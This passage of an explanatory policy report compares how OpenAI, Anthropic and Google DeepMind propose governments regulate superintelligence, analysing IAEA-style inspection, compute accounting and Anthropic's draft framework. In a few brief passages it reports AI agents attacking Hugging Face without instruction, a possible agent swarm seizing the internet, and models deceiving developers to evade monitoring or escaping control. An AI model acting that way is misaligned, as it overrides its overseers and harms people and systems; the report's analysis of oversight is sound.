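# What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind want governments and international bodies to do about superintelligence

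## The end stage and the powers a government could hold over it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable AI models in the West. All three expect to build systems that outdo human experts at most tasks and take over much of the work of building their successors. The end stage is the period in which both happen. Since 2023 the companies' leaders have told governments what to do about it, and their proposals include international inspectors, an industry-funded testing body and a legal brake on training.

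Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and often signs its policy statements with its president, Greg Brockman. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic went public in mid-November 2026, in what The Business Times, in *‘Beyond our control’*, described as the biggest initial public offering in history. Demis Hassabis, a Nobel laureate, co-founded and runs Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google and makes the Gemini models.

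The documents these men publish do not all carry the same weight. Hassabis set out his plan on 14 July 2026 in a newsletter under his own name, and Axios called it a "personal manifesto" in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). It is a leader's essay and doesn't commit Google to anything. Amodei also writes on a personal site. When he published *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, Anthropic released a separate legislative proposal on model testing. The essay covers tax, drug approval and autonomous weapons, while the proposal is the company's own draft of what Congress should enact. A lobbying position is narrower still, since it supports or opposes a particular bill. Anthropic backed state transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois, and in November Amodei endorsed three federal bills on the export of chips and related technology.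 OpenAI tends to blur these distinctions, since its statement of 30 November 2026 bears the names of Altman, Brockman and the company.

### What each lab expects, and when

OpenAI calls the end stage superintelligence. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), co-founders Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever used the term for systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. They thought AI could conceivably, within ten years, exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

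That was a loose forecast, and OpenAI now relies less on dates to make its case. In OpenAI's November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they would mark the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, and other evaluations. Altman came closest to giving a date in his own post that day, where he wrote that society will "soon" have to decide how much smarter than people AI may become.

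Amodei prefers the term Powerful AI, which he describes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In February 2025, after a summit in Paris, Anthropic expected it possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that another year or two of the existing trend would probably be enough, which points to 2027 or 2028. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models, was beginning across the industry and had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. He did not claim that self-improvement was "full", meaning that no human takes part. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being instructed to, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with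 a network of hijacked computers.

Hassabis uses the term AGI, by which he means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wrote that AGI is "probably only a few short years away" and guessed that its impact might be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. His co-founder Shane Legg considers a "minimal AGI" possible as early as 2028, according to The Decoder's article *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*. Hassabis told Axios that open-source models outside any government's control could have serious cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months.

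These forecasts are about different things. Hassabis predicts when a machine will equal the human mind, Amodei predicts when there will be a whole population of genius-level machines, and OpenAI's 2023 forecast was for something beyond AGI. The forecasters also have interests at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to go public, and advertising a $30 trillion market, when its chief executive called for a slower pace. Readers who discount the dates for that reason can still ask whether the companies' proposals fit their stated beliefs.

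### Why they think product rules fall short

Ordinary product regulation sets standards for finished products and applies when they go on sale or harm someone. In 2023 OpenAI thought roughly this approach was enough for the models of the day, because it judged their risks comparable to those of other internet technologies. It considered superintelligence different because it might threaten human existence, and regulating after the fact would be too late. Altman took a similar position in September 2026, when he told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

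Altman and Brockman gave another reason in the November statement. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that does what its makers intend, may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. This concern applies even to a system with no defects for a product test to find.

Amodei is harder to classify, because in June he asked for something very like product regulation. He compared AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, and criticized the weaker transparency rules that Anthropic itself had supported in 2025. He defended the earlier caution by saying that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have produced paperwork and missed the danger. But he also wrote that the most powerful systems may eventually look less like airplanes and more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon, and would then call for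 harsher measures.

By November Amodei had already moved part of the way. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, he wants risk assessments to be mandatory for training a model and using it inside the lab, as well as for selling it. Recursive self-improvement is the reason to cover the earlier stages, since a model that helps build its successor may do its most consequential work inside the company, before there are any customers to protect.

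The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei's position depends on the assumption that good engineering and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, which Amodei asserts more than he argues for. If the assumption is wrong, a regulator could certify careful work that still leaves the risk unacceptably high.

Hassabis objects to fixed standards because capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's understanding of them. He wants experts to revise evaluations perhaps every quarter and drop tests that models have mastered. Amodei noted that Congress can take several years to act, and he forecast that AI could go from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses in that time. An agency that needed new legislation for each power would therefore always act too late.

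### Six powers, from weak to strong

What a government could do about the end stage depends on which powers it holds. In rough order of strength:

1. To be informed. Under transparency laws of the kind Anthropic supported in California, developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents.
2. To test. The US Commerce Department took part in testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its public release in July 2026. This is pre-release testing, the examination of a finished model for dangerous abilities before customers can use it.
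3. To block a release. Anthropic's June proposal would let the government keep a model off the market if it found, in light of an outside assessment, that the risks were unacceptable.
4. To stop or slow training. Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use their newest model to build the next one.
5. To run the project itself. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that major governments could set up a joint project and fold many existing efforts into it.
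6. To agree limits with other states. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety, though what he could point to in November was a hotline for reporting incidents, which limits nothing.

The largest increase in a government's power is from blocking a release to stopping training. A regulator that can only block releases cannot control a model that a lab keeps for its own research, and at the end stage those may be the models that matter most. Pacing means slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. It requires some power over what labs do internally.

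Each power also has a voluntary and a compulsory form, and a scheme can move from one to the other. Under Hassabis's plan, labs would at first voluntarily share models for review up to 30 days before release. Later, once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them to enter the US market. This would turn a power to examine models into a power to block them, even if the tests hardly changed.

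The rules must also define which models they cover. Anthropic's June proposal uses a compute threshold, under which a rule applies to models trained with more than a set number of operations (FLOP). Hassabis would instead use scores on a changing set of benchmarks. A compute threshold is easier to check, but it can miss a model that develops dangerous capabilities with less computation.

The labs have modeled these powers on existing institutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to verify that states are not diverting material to weapons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs before the aircraft may carry passengers in the United States. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, industry-funded body that polices American brokers and is overseen by a federal agency. CERN, the particle physics laboratory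 near Geneva, lets its member states pool money and scientists for joint research.

CERN is the loosest fit, since none of the labs' main documents mentions it, but it is the obvious precedent for a shared project. Altman described such a project to his staff in October 2026 as one of three possible routes, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The Chinese business site Huxiu relayed more of that report in *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026). Altman preferred an international regulator like the IAEA. The second route was a merger of the main labs, which he called the "Demis plan". He rejected the third, in which one company would get far enough ahead to stop everyone else. He also told employees that OpenAI could not give ground to competitors in the meantime. These are secondhand accounts of a private meeting, so they carry less weight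 than a signed statement. Still, the route Altman rejected shows that a company might hold the power to stop AI development if no state does.

### Constrain and ratify

Constraining a lab means making it do, delay or give up something when it would otherwise have chosen not to, whereas ratifying means giving official standing to what the lab already does or has decided.

In June 2026, the US government constrained Anthropic by freezing its most powerful models overnight with an export-control order. Axios reported that Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established rules for doing so. The government has also ratified a commitment Anthropic had already made. In September, Amodei committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners with continuing, employee-like access to a lab. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence,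 a voluntary agreement between the administration and leading AI companies, then advocated similar steps across the industry, without adding to what Anthropic had promised on this point.

Some cases are harder to classify. After the freeze, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, hoping to avoid the same treatment. No order compelled it, but it was still constrained, because it changed its plans in response to what the state might do. A single rule can also ratify one company's practice and constrain another's. A legal duty to admit evaluators would change little for Anthropic but would bind a competitor that preferred to keep outsiders away. Ratification still has value, because a company can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes but needs a legislature to rewrite a statute.

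The difference matters most when the regulated companies write the first draft of the rules. A lab knows what it already does, what it plans to do anyway, and what would hurt its rivals, so it can propose a rule that places little burden on it but looks like self-denial to outsiders. Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, noted that Amodei was asking Washington to impose his own proposals on every frontier company while advertising that Anthropic had adopted some of them.

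This worry is usually called regulatory capture. Hassabis's exemption for startups and academic models seems to address only half of it, though The Decoder thought he had avoided the problem. The exemption keeps big companies from overloading small ones with rules, but it doesn't stop big companies from helping to design the tests for their own models, and Hassabis would have the labs consulted on the first round. Consulting them makes some sense because they know more about these systems than any official does, and Amodei himself cites the old argument that regulators lack the information to make good decisions. Hassabis's answer is that the body should eventually write its own tests, which the labs can't see in advance.

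*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that federal legislation had largely stalled but that the Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, might advance it. A federal law could also pre-empt state rules, removing those that already exist and stopping states from making new ones on the same matter. Amodei opposes broad pre-emption, as thezvi observed, and presents his five principles as a minimum.

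The table gives the document in which each lab's leaders most clearly tied their plan to an existing institution.

| Lab | Model institution | Main document | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | IAEA | *Governance of superintelligence* | 22 May 2023 |
| Anthropic | FAA | *Policy on the AI Exponential*, with a separate legislative proposal | June 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | FINRA | *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* | 14 July 2026 |

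## An international inspectorate: OpenAI's 2023 proposal

OpenAI's plan, published in May 2023 in a post of under a thousand words, is the oldest and least detailed of the three. The week before, as Quartz reported, Altman had asked Congress for a national agency to license large AI models. In the post, OpenAI went further and called for an international authority over the most powerful systems, modeled on the IAEA.

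### The proposal, step by step

OpenAI's founders wanted the authority to cover any "effort" above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. An effort is a whole project, so the authority could presumably look into a lab's research before the lab had finished a model. The founders didn't specify how much compute would meet the threshold or how to measure capability.

Above the threshold, the authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether a developer meets safety standards, restrict how widely it deploys a model and set the level of security it must keep. Security presumably means protecting the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The founders thought tracking compute and energy use might make this workable. They didn't list a power to stop training, although elsewhere in the post they raised the possibility of limiting yearly capability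 growth.

OpenAI suggested creating the agency in stages. Companies would first voluntarily adopt parts of what it might one day require, then individual countries would impose those requirements, and the international body would come last. OpenAI didn't say what should prompt the move from one stage to the next.

The agency would deal only with existential risk and leave countries to decide matters such as what an AI may say. This narrow remit makes it easier for governments that agree on little else to join, since states could admit the inspectors whether they censor chatbots or have constitutions that forbid censorship. It would also exclude fraud, lost jobs and most other harms short of catastrophe.

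Companies and open-source projects below a "significant capability threshold" would face no licenses or audits of this kind. No existing model had reached that threshold in May 2023, so the requirements would have applied only to future models and not to the products OpenAI was then selling.

The founders also explained why they would rather supervise superintelligence than stop it. They wrote that its benefits were enormous, the cost of building it fell every year, more groups were building it, and it was part of the technological path the field was already on. They argued that stopping it would therefore require "something like a global surveillance regime", which might fail anyway.

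The founders' argument also counts against their own proposal, because falling costs and a growing number of builders make an inspectorate harder to run too. And an authority that can find all projects above a threshold and restrict what they deploy already has most of what it would need to forbid them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), subtitled *Building the Pause Button*, takes the same nuclear regime as a precedent for a compute treaty. The founders' claim is more convincing when applied to a permanent ban, which would eventually have to reach developers with very modest resources.

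### How the IAEA inspects

Governments opened the IAEA's statute for signature in October 1956, and the agency began in 1957. It had two jobs, to spread civilian nuclear technology and to make sure nobody used its help for military purposes. The second job grew with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), drawing on work by Klein and Patrick, describes the bargain behind the treaty. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA checks. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament.

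The IAEA's statute gives its inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" and to anyone whose job involves the materials under safeguards, the agency's term for its system of checks. The state may send officials to accompany the inspectors but may not delay them. But these rights apply only where the state has consented to safeguards in a separate agreement, which it negotiates voluntarily. The IAEA has explained to its members that joining the agency does not in itself submit a state to safeguards.

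How much inspection a state accepts depends on its type of agreement with the IAEA. The agency's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, the model text for most NPT members, covers all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities. India, Israel and Pakistan accept checks only on particular items. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty have "voluntary offer" agreements, under which the state lists eligible facilities and the agency chooses some of them to inspect. These five include the United States and China, where the leading AI developers work. An AI agency that closely copied the IAEA would therefore inspect countries with little AI development more thoroughly than the United States and China.

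Inspectors' daily work is to compare each state's account of its nuclear material, divided into areas small enough to measure, with what they find. Suppose a plant starts the period with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg. Its books should show 90 kg. If a physical count finds 88 kg, the missing 2 kg are "material unaccounted for". Some of that may be measurement error, so the IAEA uses statistics to decide when to investigate a gap. Its 2001 glossary of safeguards terms sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, and the chance of detecting a diversion at 90% where the agency wants a high level of assurance and 20% where it accepts a low one. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits.

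The agency also has to decide how much missing material matters and how quickly it must detect the loss. Its unit is the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive after allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA's 2022 glossary lists these quantities and the time a state would need to turn each material into weapon components. The timeliness goals for detection come from the 2001 edition.

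| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon components | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

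These goals apply in full where the agency has not concluded that a state is free of undeclared material. Even then, a state that diverts plutonium metal might finish its weapon components within ten days, about three weeks before the end of the month that the goal allows for detection.

The quantities are also partly a matter of choice. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because the department makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its members would have to fund the extra inspections for an agency Moore describes as chronically underfunded.

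Another weakness of bookkeeping is that it covers only what a state declares. In the 1990s, after undeclared nuclear material and activities were discovered in some states with full agreements, the agency began to assess each state's nuclear program as a whole. In 1997 it also drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but each state has to accept the protocol separately.

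### When a state refuses

Under the agency's statute, inspectors report violations to the director general, who informs the Board of Governors, a group of 35 states. The board calls on the offending state to correct the violation and reports the matter to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still refuses, the board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The full membership can suspend the state's privileges. These penalties mainly hurt states that depend on the agency's help.

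Only the Security Council can impose stronger measures. In 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the council for failing to cooperate with an investigation. The council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities, then imposed sanctions when it refused. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) contrasts that case with the current one, in which Russia and China opposed the referral and can veto any council action.

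The later case also shows how long the procedure can take. On 12 June 2025 the board found that Iran had breached its obligations by failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The UK Government (2025) acknowledged at the time that the resolution put off the required report to the Security Council. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, the United States soon joined in, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency. The board then deferred the report three more times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). On 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after the finding, it voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to send the case to the Security Council.

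By then the agency couldn't say where the material was. Before the strikes it had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. At 60%, that would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency believed that over 200 kg remained at one site, but Iran had not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. Despite having a good estimate of the stock and a formal finding of non-compliance, the IAEA had no means of getting its inspectors in.

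The IAEA's members designed it this way. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes a division of labor in which the international body verifies and reports, while national authorities regulate the nuclear industry and protect nuclear material. The IAEA's statute lets it approve designs and require safety measures for projects it assists, but gives it no general power to close a reactor.

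OpenAI's founders were therefore asking for a body with more power than the IAEA. Inspections and audits have clear nuclear counterparts, but the power to restrict deployment or dictate security at any lab in the world would exceed what governments gave the IAEA. If the AI body relied on the Security Council for enforcement, as the IAEA does, the United States and China could each veto action against its own companies.

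### What chips share with plutonium

The nuclear analogy works best for hardware. Advanced AI chips are physical, expensive and difficult to make, and a cluster large enough for frontier training needs buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares training a model to enriching uranium in centrifuges, because both are industrial processes that outsiders can monitor while they are under way. A state would struggle to hide the largest training runs of 2030, which the paper estimates will, if trends continue, be 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's and use 5 gigawatts of power and chips equivalent to tens of millions of Nvidia H100s.

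The comparison with plutonium is much weaker for the model weights that a cluster produces. The theft of 8 kg of plutonium leaves a shortfall that the next count should reveal, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. The copy also works immediately, whereas plutonium takes time to convert for use in a weapon, which gives nuclear inspectors extra time. If a developer publishes the weights, there is no longer a single holder to inspect. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to put much of its effort into preventing theft, a job the nuclear regime leaves to states.

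Algorithms are even harder to control. A better training method lets a developer reach the same capability with fewer chips, and it can spread through a published paper or an engineer who changes jobs. Physics doesn't allow a comparable reduction in the fissile material needed for a weapon. The IAEA still uses its uranium figures, which a history quoted in the Moore article traces to 1980.

Private companies run many of the world's nuclear reactors, so private ownership is a smaller difference between AI and nuclear power than it may seem. The IAEA's model agreement requires the agency to protect commercial secrets and avoid undue interference in how plants operate. The state signs the agreement, so it needs the legal power to make its companies admit inspectors. For AI, national law would therefore have to come before international inspection, which is the order OpenAI's founders proposed.

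Secrecy would cause more trouble. A nuclear inspector can learn exactly how much plutonium a plant holds without obtaining any, but an inspector who learns how a lab trained its best model could leave with knowledge that rival companies and governments badly want. This risk would grow as the authority examined a project more closely, and states would have reason to suspect that some inspectors were spies.

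### Keeping accounts of compute

An inspectorate could still try to keep accounts for AI based on computation, the part it can count. Total computation is the number of chips multiplied by the useful operations each performs per second and by the seconds they run. Inspectors could check chips against manufacturers' sales records, seal them in place and meter their electricity.

It would be hardest to verify what the chips were doing. A developer can use the same hardware to train a model and to serve it to customers, and a power meter gives only weak evidence of which is happening. Inspectors would need logs that the operator couldn't falsify, and perhaps the right to repeat a sample of the computation and compare results. The literature review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that where formal verification is intractable, researchers turn to other lessons from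 nuclear arms control: transparency, confidence-building measures and contact between experts. These can reduce suspicion between states, but they wouldn't catch a state determined to cheat.

Suppose the ledger works perfectly. A developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed. The cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so the run takes 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days. If the compute needed to reach the same capability falls to a third each year, then two years later the run needs a ninth as much, about 5.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and the same cluster finishes it in 16 days.

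| Years later | Operations for the same capability | Days on 100,000 chips | Chips needed if the run takes 145 days | Share of the original cluster's yearly capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145 | 100,000 | 40% |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 48 | 33,000 | 13% |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 16 | 11,000 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 5 | 3,700 | 1.5% |

The result is sensitive to the assumption that efficiency triples each year. If efficiency doubles each year instead, the run takes 36 days after two years, and if it quadruples, the run takes 9. The rate could rise at the end stage, because AI models would be helping to find better methods.

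A fixed threshold of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would just cover the original run and miss every later run that reached the same capability. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁶, a fifth of the original run, would delay this by only about 18 months.

Inspections would also have to become more frequent. Inspectors who visited every three months would be sure to arrive at least once during a 145-day run. Two years later, a developer could start and finish the same run between two monthly visits. Smaller accounting errors would matter too. To hide the original run, the operator would have to misreport 40% of what its cluster did that year, but after two years, misreporting less than 5% would be enough. Moore reasons that halving the quantity of plutonium means inspecting twice as often. By the same reasoning, an agency would have to triple its inspections every year to keep up.

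A fixed threshold would still catch the richest developers, because they usually spend efficiency gains on stronger models. Over time, though, it would miss followers, who can match earlier frontier models with a fraction of the compute. After two years, 5 × 10²⁶ operations would produce a capability that once needed 4.5 × 10²⁷. How much this matters depends on the danger. If the worry is a model that can outwit every institution of its day, the leaders matter most. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous when a smaller company trains it two years later, unless defenses have improved.

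Regulators could cut the threshold by two-thirds each year, but that would cover more and more of the smaller developers OpenAI's founders wanted to leave alone. After four years of threefold annual gains, about 1,200 chips could repeat the original run in 145 days. An agency that tried to keep that capability under inspection indefinitely would come to resemble a global surveillance regime, and the founders argued against attempting a ban because it would require one.

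The proposal also mentioned a threshold based on capability, which would remain useful as training became more efficient. But a developer can estimate compute before a training run starts, while capability can be measured only once a model exists. An authority would probably need both, using compute to decide whom to inspect and capability tests to decide what to restrict.

### Objections and replies

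Most writers on an "IAEA for AI" stress the differences between AI and nuclear technology, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. One objection in that literature is that states do not agree on the danger of AI as they did on the danger of the bomb after Hiroshima. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* replies that the leading states already agree, to a remarkable degree, that frontier AI could pose serious challenges to national security. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because a government that considers AI vital to its security may want to keep foreign inspectors away from it. The nuclear powers have never opened their weapons programs to the IAEA.

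Even with the consensus that followed Hiroshima, international nuclear oversight developed slowly. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded twelve years after the bombing, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came eleven years after that.

Critics also object that AI is intangible software. The same 2025 paper accepts this for a trained model but not for training, which needs costly equipment and energy. This reply is sound for the largest training runs and is the best argument for putting inspectors in data centers early. But as the worked example shows, a capability that first needs a giant cluster may not need one for long.

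Others reject the model because they think the IAEA has failed. The paper answers that most assessments credit the agency with building consensus on safeguards and monitoring for non-compliance. Iran's case partly supports both sides. The agency noticed the breach, investigated it for years and reported it, as its members created it to do. Critics who call this a failure are blaming the agency for lacking a power that states did not give it.

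*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that nuclear safeguards depend on a material inspectors can measure, and that AI capabilities have no equivalent. Unless the designers of an AI agency solve that problem, the paper argues, they will copy the nuclear institution without the knowledge that makes it work. Compute accounting is a partial answer because it measures only an input to AI development, and the link between compute and danger changes every year.

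The paper also calls the nuclear regime a form of domination, because the five permanent members of the Security Council keep the weapons they forbid to others. An AI agency would have the same problem if the countries with frontier labs wrote its rules. The IAEA has a similar bias, because under its statute the outgoing board gives ten seats to the members most advanced in nuclear technology. OpenAI's founders wanted people around the world to set the bounds for AI systems democratically, but admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

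OpenAI's 2023 post also did not explain why a country without a frontier lab should join. The NPT offered such countries reactors and know-how, while the post offers them safety and, perhaps, a share of the general benefits. In October 2026, Altman described to his staff a possible merger of labs that would come closer to a bargain. The joint organization could make its models available to participating countries, according to Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final “terrível”* (2026). An inspectorate could offer the same access, or guaranteed access to chips, to countries that admit inspectors. It could then impose a penalty of its own by withdrawing that access.

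Several researchers would draw on more than one model. The 2025 literature review describes proposals that take some functions from the IAEA and others from bodies such as CERN, the UN's climate panel and its civil aviation organization. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds the treaty on chemical weapons as another model, which, like the NPT, combines binding obligations with technical inspections.

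### Who would have to create it

Companies could carry out the voluntary first stage of OpenAI's proposal, and national legislatures could carry out the second. The three labs can't create the international inspectorate themselves, even together, because states would have to negotiate and ratify a treaty, pay for inspectors and give them legal access to private data centers.

The IAEA's founders also had to deal with rival powers. They required eighteen states to ratify the statute before it took effect, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Soviet Union and the United States both sat on the commission that prepared the agency's first meetings. An AI inspectorate would need both the United States and China as members, because if either stayed out, it would have no access to many of the projects it was meant to monitor.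 The US-led group that Altman separately called for in 2026 would start with a narrower membership.

The 2023 post contains no draft treaty and no date. It doesn't name a government to convene talks or an event that should begin them. The founders wrote only that the world would likely need such a body "eventually". That vagueness was reasonable for a first sketch, when they thought superintelligence might be as much as ten years off.

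OpenAI's 2023 proposal is harder to defend alongside Altman's later forecasts. At a summit in India in February 2026, he said that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away and that the world "may need something like the IAEA" (Hindustan Times, *Couple of years away from superintelligence*). He added that the body would have to respond rapidly to changing circumstances. The IAEA's board took fifteen months to pass a single finding to the Security Council, so he was asking for a body that acts much faster than the IAEA.

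By October 2026 OpenAI had still not adopted the idea as company policy. Inc. Russia, citing The Information's account of Altman's talk to staff, reported that OpenAI's leaders planned to decide within the next year which of his three routes to support.

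## A national regulator that can block a model: Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals

Congress could create a national regulator by passing a law, without a treaty, and most of the companies it would supervise are American. OpenAI asked for one first, in 2023, but Anthropic has since described one in much more detail.

### Why Anthropic asked only for transparency

Until 2025, Anthropic's main request on safety was that developers disclose how they tested their models and what went wrong. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June 2026, Amodei explained this with the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He hoped disclosure would show which risks were real, so that later laws could target them.

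Amodei's experience with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary commitment to safety measures for more capable models, had made him wary of setting requirements early. He wrote that when Anthropic fixes its requirements in advance, unimportant items are likely to take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Anthropic can rewrite its policy when this happens, but a statute is much harder to change. He gave this as the reason for his mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risk.

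Waiting for evidence helps only if someone acts on it, and Amodei thought the evidence had arrived with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to the summary Anthropic published with his essay, the model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei expected that biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from models acting autonomously might come not long after. Disclosure would inform the public about such a model but wouldn't stop a company from releasing it.

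He also thought governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology. The strategy he was defending caused part of that lag, since Congress would have had to start drafting well before Mythos to have a law ready for it. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that his new ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

### What the June framework contains

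Anthropic (2026) published the *Advanced AI Framework* with the essay. The framework sets out what a law should require. It lists recommended provisions, with several options for the hardest part, and a legislature would still have to turn it into a bill.

The rules would apply only to a developer that develops models taking more than 10²⁵ operations to train and that either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier worked example would pass 10²⁵ operations in about three days, so the compute threshold excludes few serious developers. Small developers would be exempt mainly because they fall below the financial thresholds.

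Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, reported a complaint that today's frontier models use about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶. The gap is real, but the complaint omits the money test. A low threshold also stays useful for longer. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, matching a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today will take 10²⁵ in a little over four years. Anthropic expects that the threshold may eventually have to refer to capabilities, and it wants an agency to review the criteria every year.

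The framework covers four risks: help with making biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that escapes human control, and the automation of research and development, in which AI does the work of AI researchers. The last counts where it could accelerate or amplify the others. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* names biological and cyber risks along with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic does not list separately.

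Covered developers would owe the public and the government several things:

- A safety framework that explains how the company evaluates each risk and names the officer responsible. The company would certify every year that it had followed its framework.
- A system card, which is a report on a model's tests, abilities and limits, whenever it releases a markedly more capable model or weakens its safeguards.
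- A risk report at least every six months, covering released models and any substantially riskier ones in use inside the company.
- A security program that protects model weights against outsiders and employees, with regular simulated break-ins. The company would tell the agency what kinds of weakness it found and whether it had fixed them.
- A report within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident. This includes the theft of weights, an injury caused by a model out of control, and a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

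Developers would test their own models first. Within six months of the law's enactment, each would also have to bring in an independent evaluator. The evaluator would get the unredacted risk report, access to the most capable models and reasonable answers to questions, and would then state in a published review whether it agreed with the company's risk estimate. Lying about compliance would be illegal, and fines would grow with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue.

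Anthropic is least sure about the power to block, for which it offers only "possible approaches". An agency could act if the developer had not completed the required reports, if the evaluator was not independent or qualified, or had too little time or access, or if the assessments had found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place. The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from deploying further covered models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, make it restrict a model already in use.

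Amodei wanted protection against political favoritism, and the framework offers Congress three ways to provide it, which can be combined. Congress could make the agency go to court for each remedy instead of imposing it directly. It could forbid the agency to act on its own estimate of risk, so that the agency could act only on the listed grounds. It could also require equal treatment of equally capable models, with a fast appeal to a judge.

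### One model under the framework

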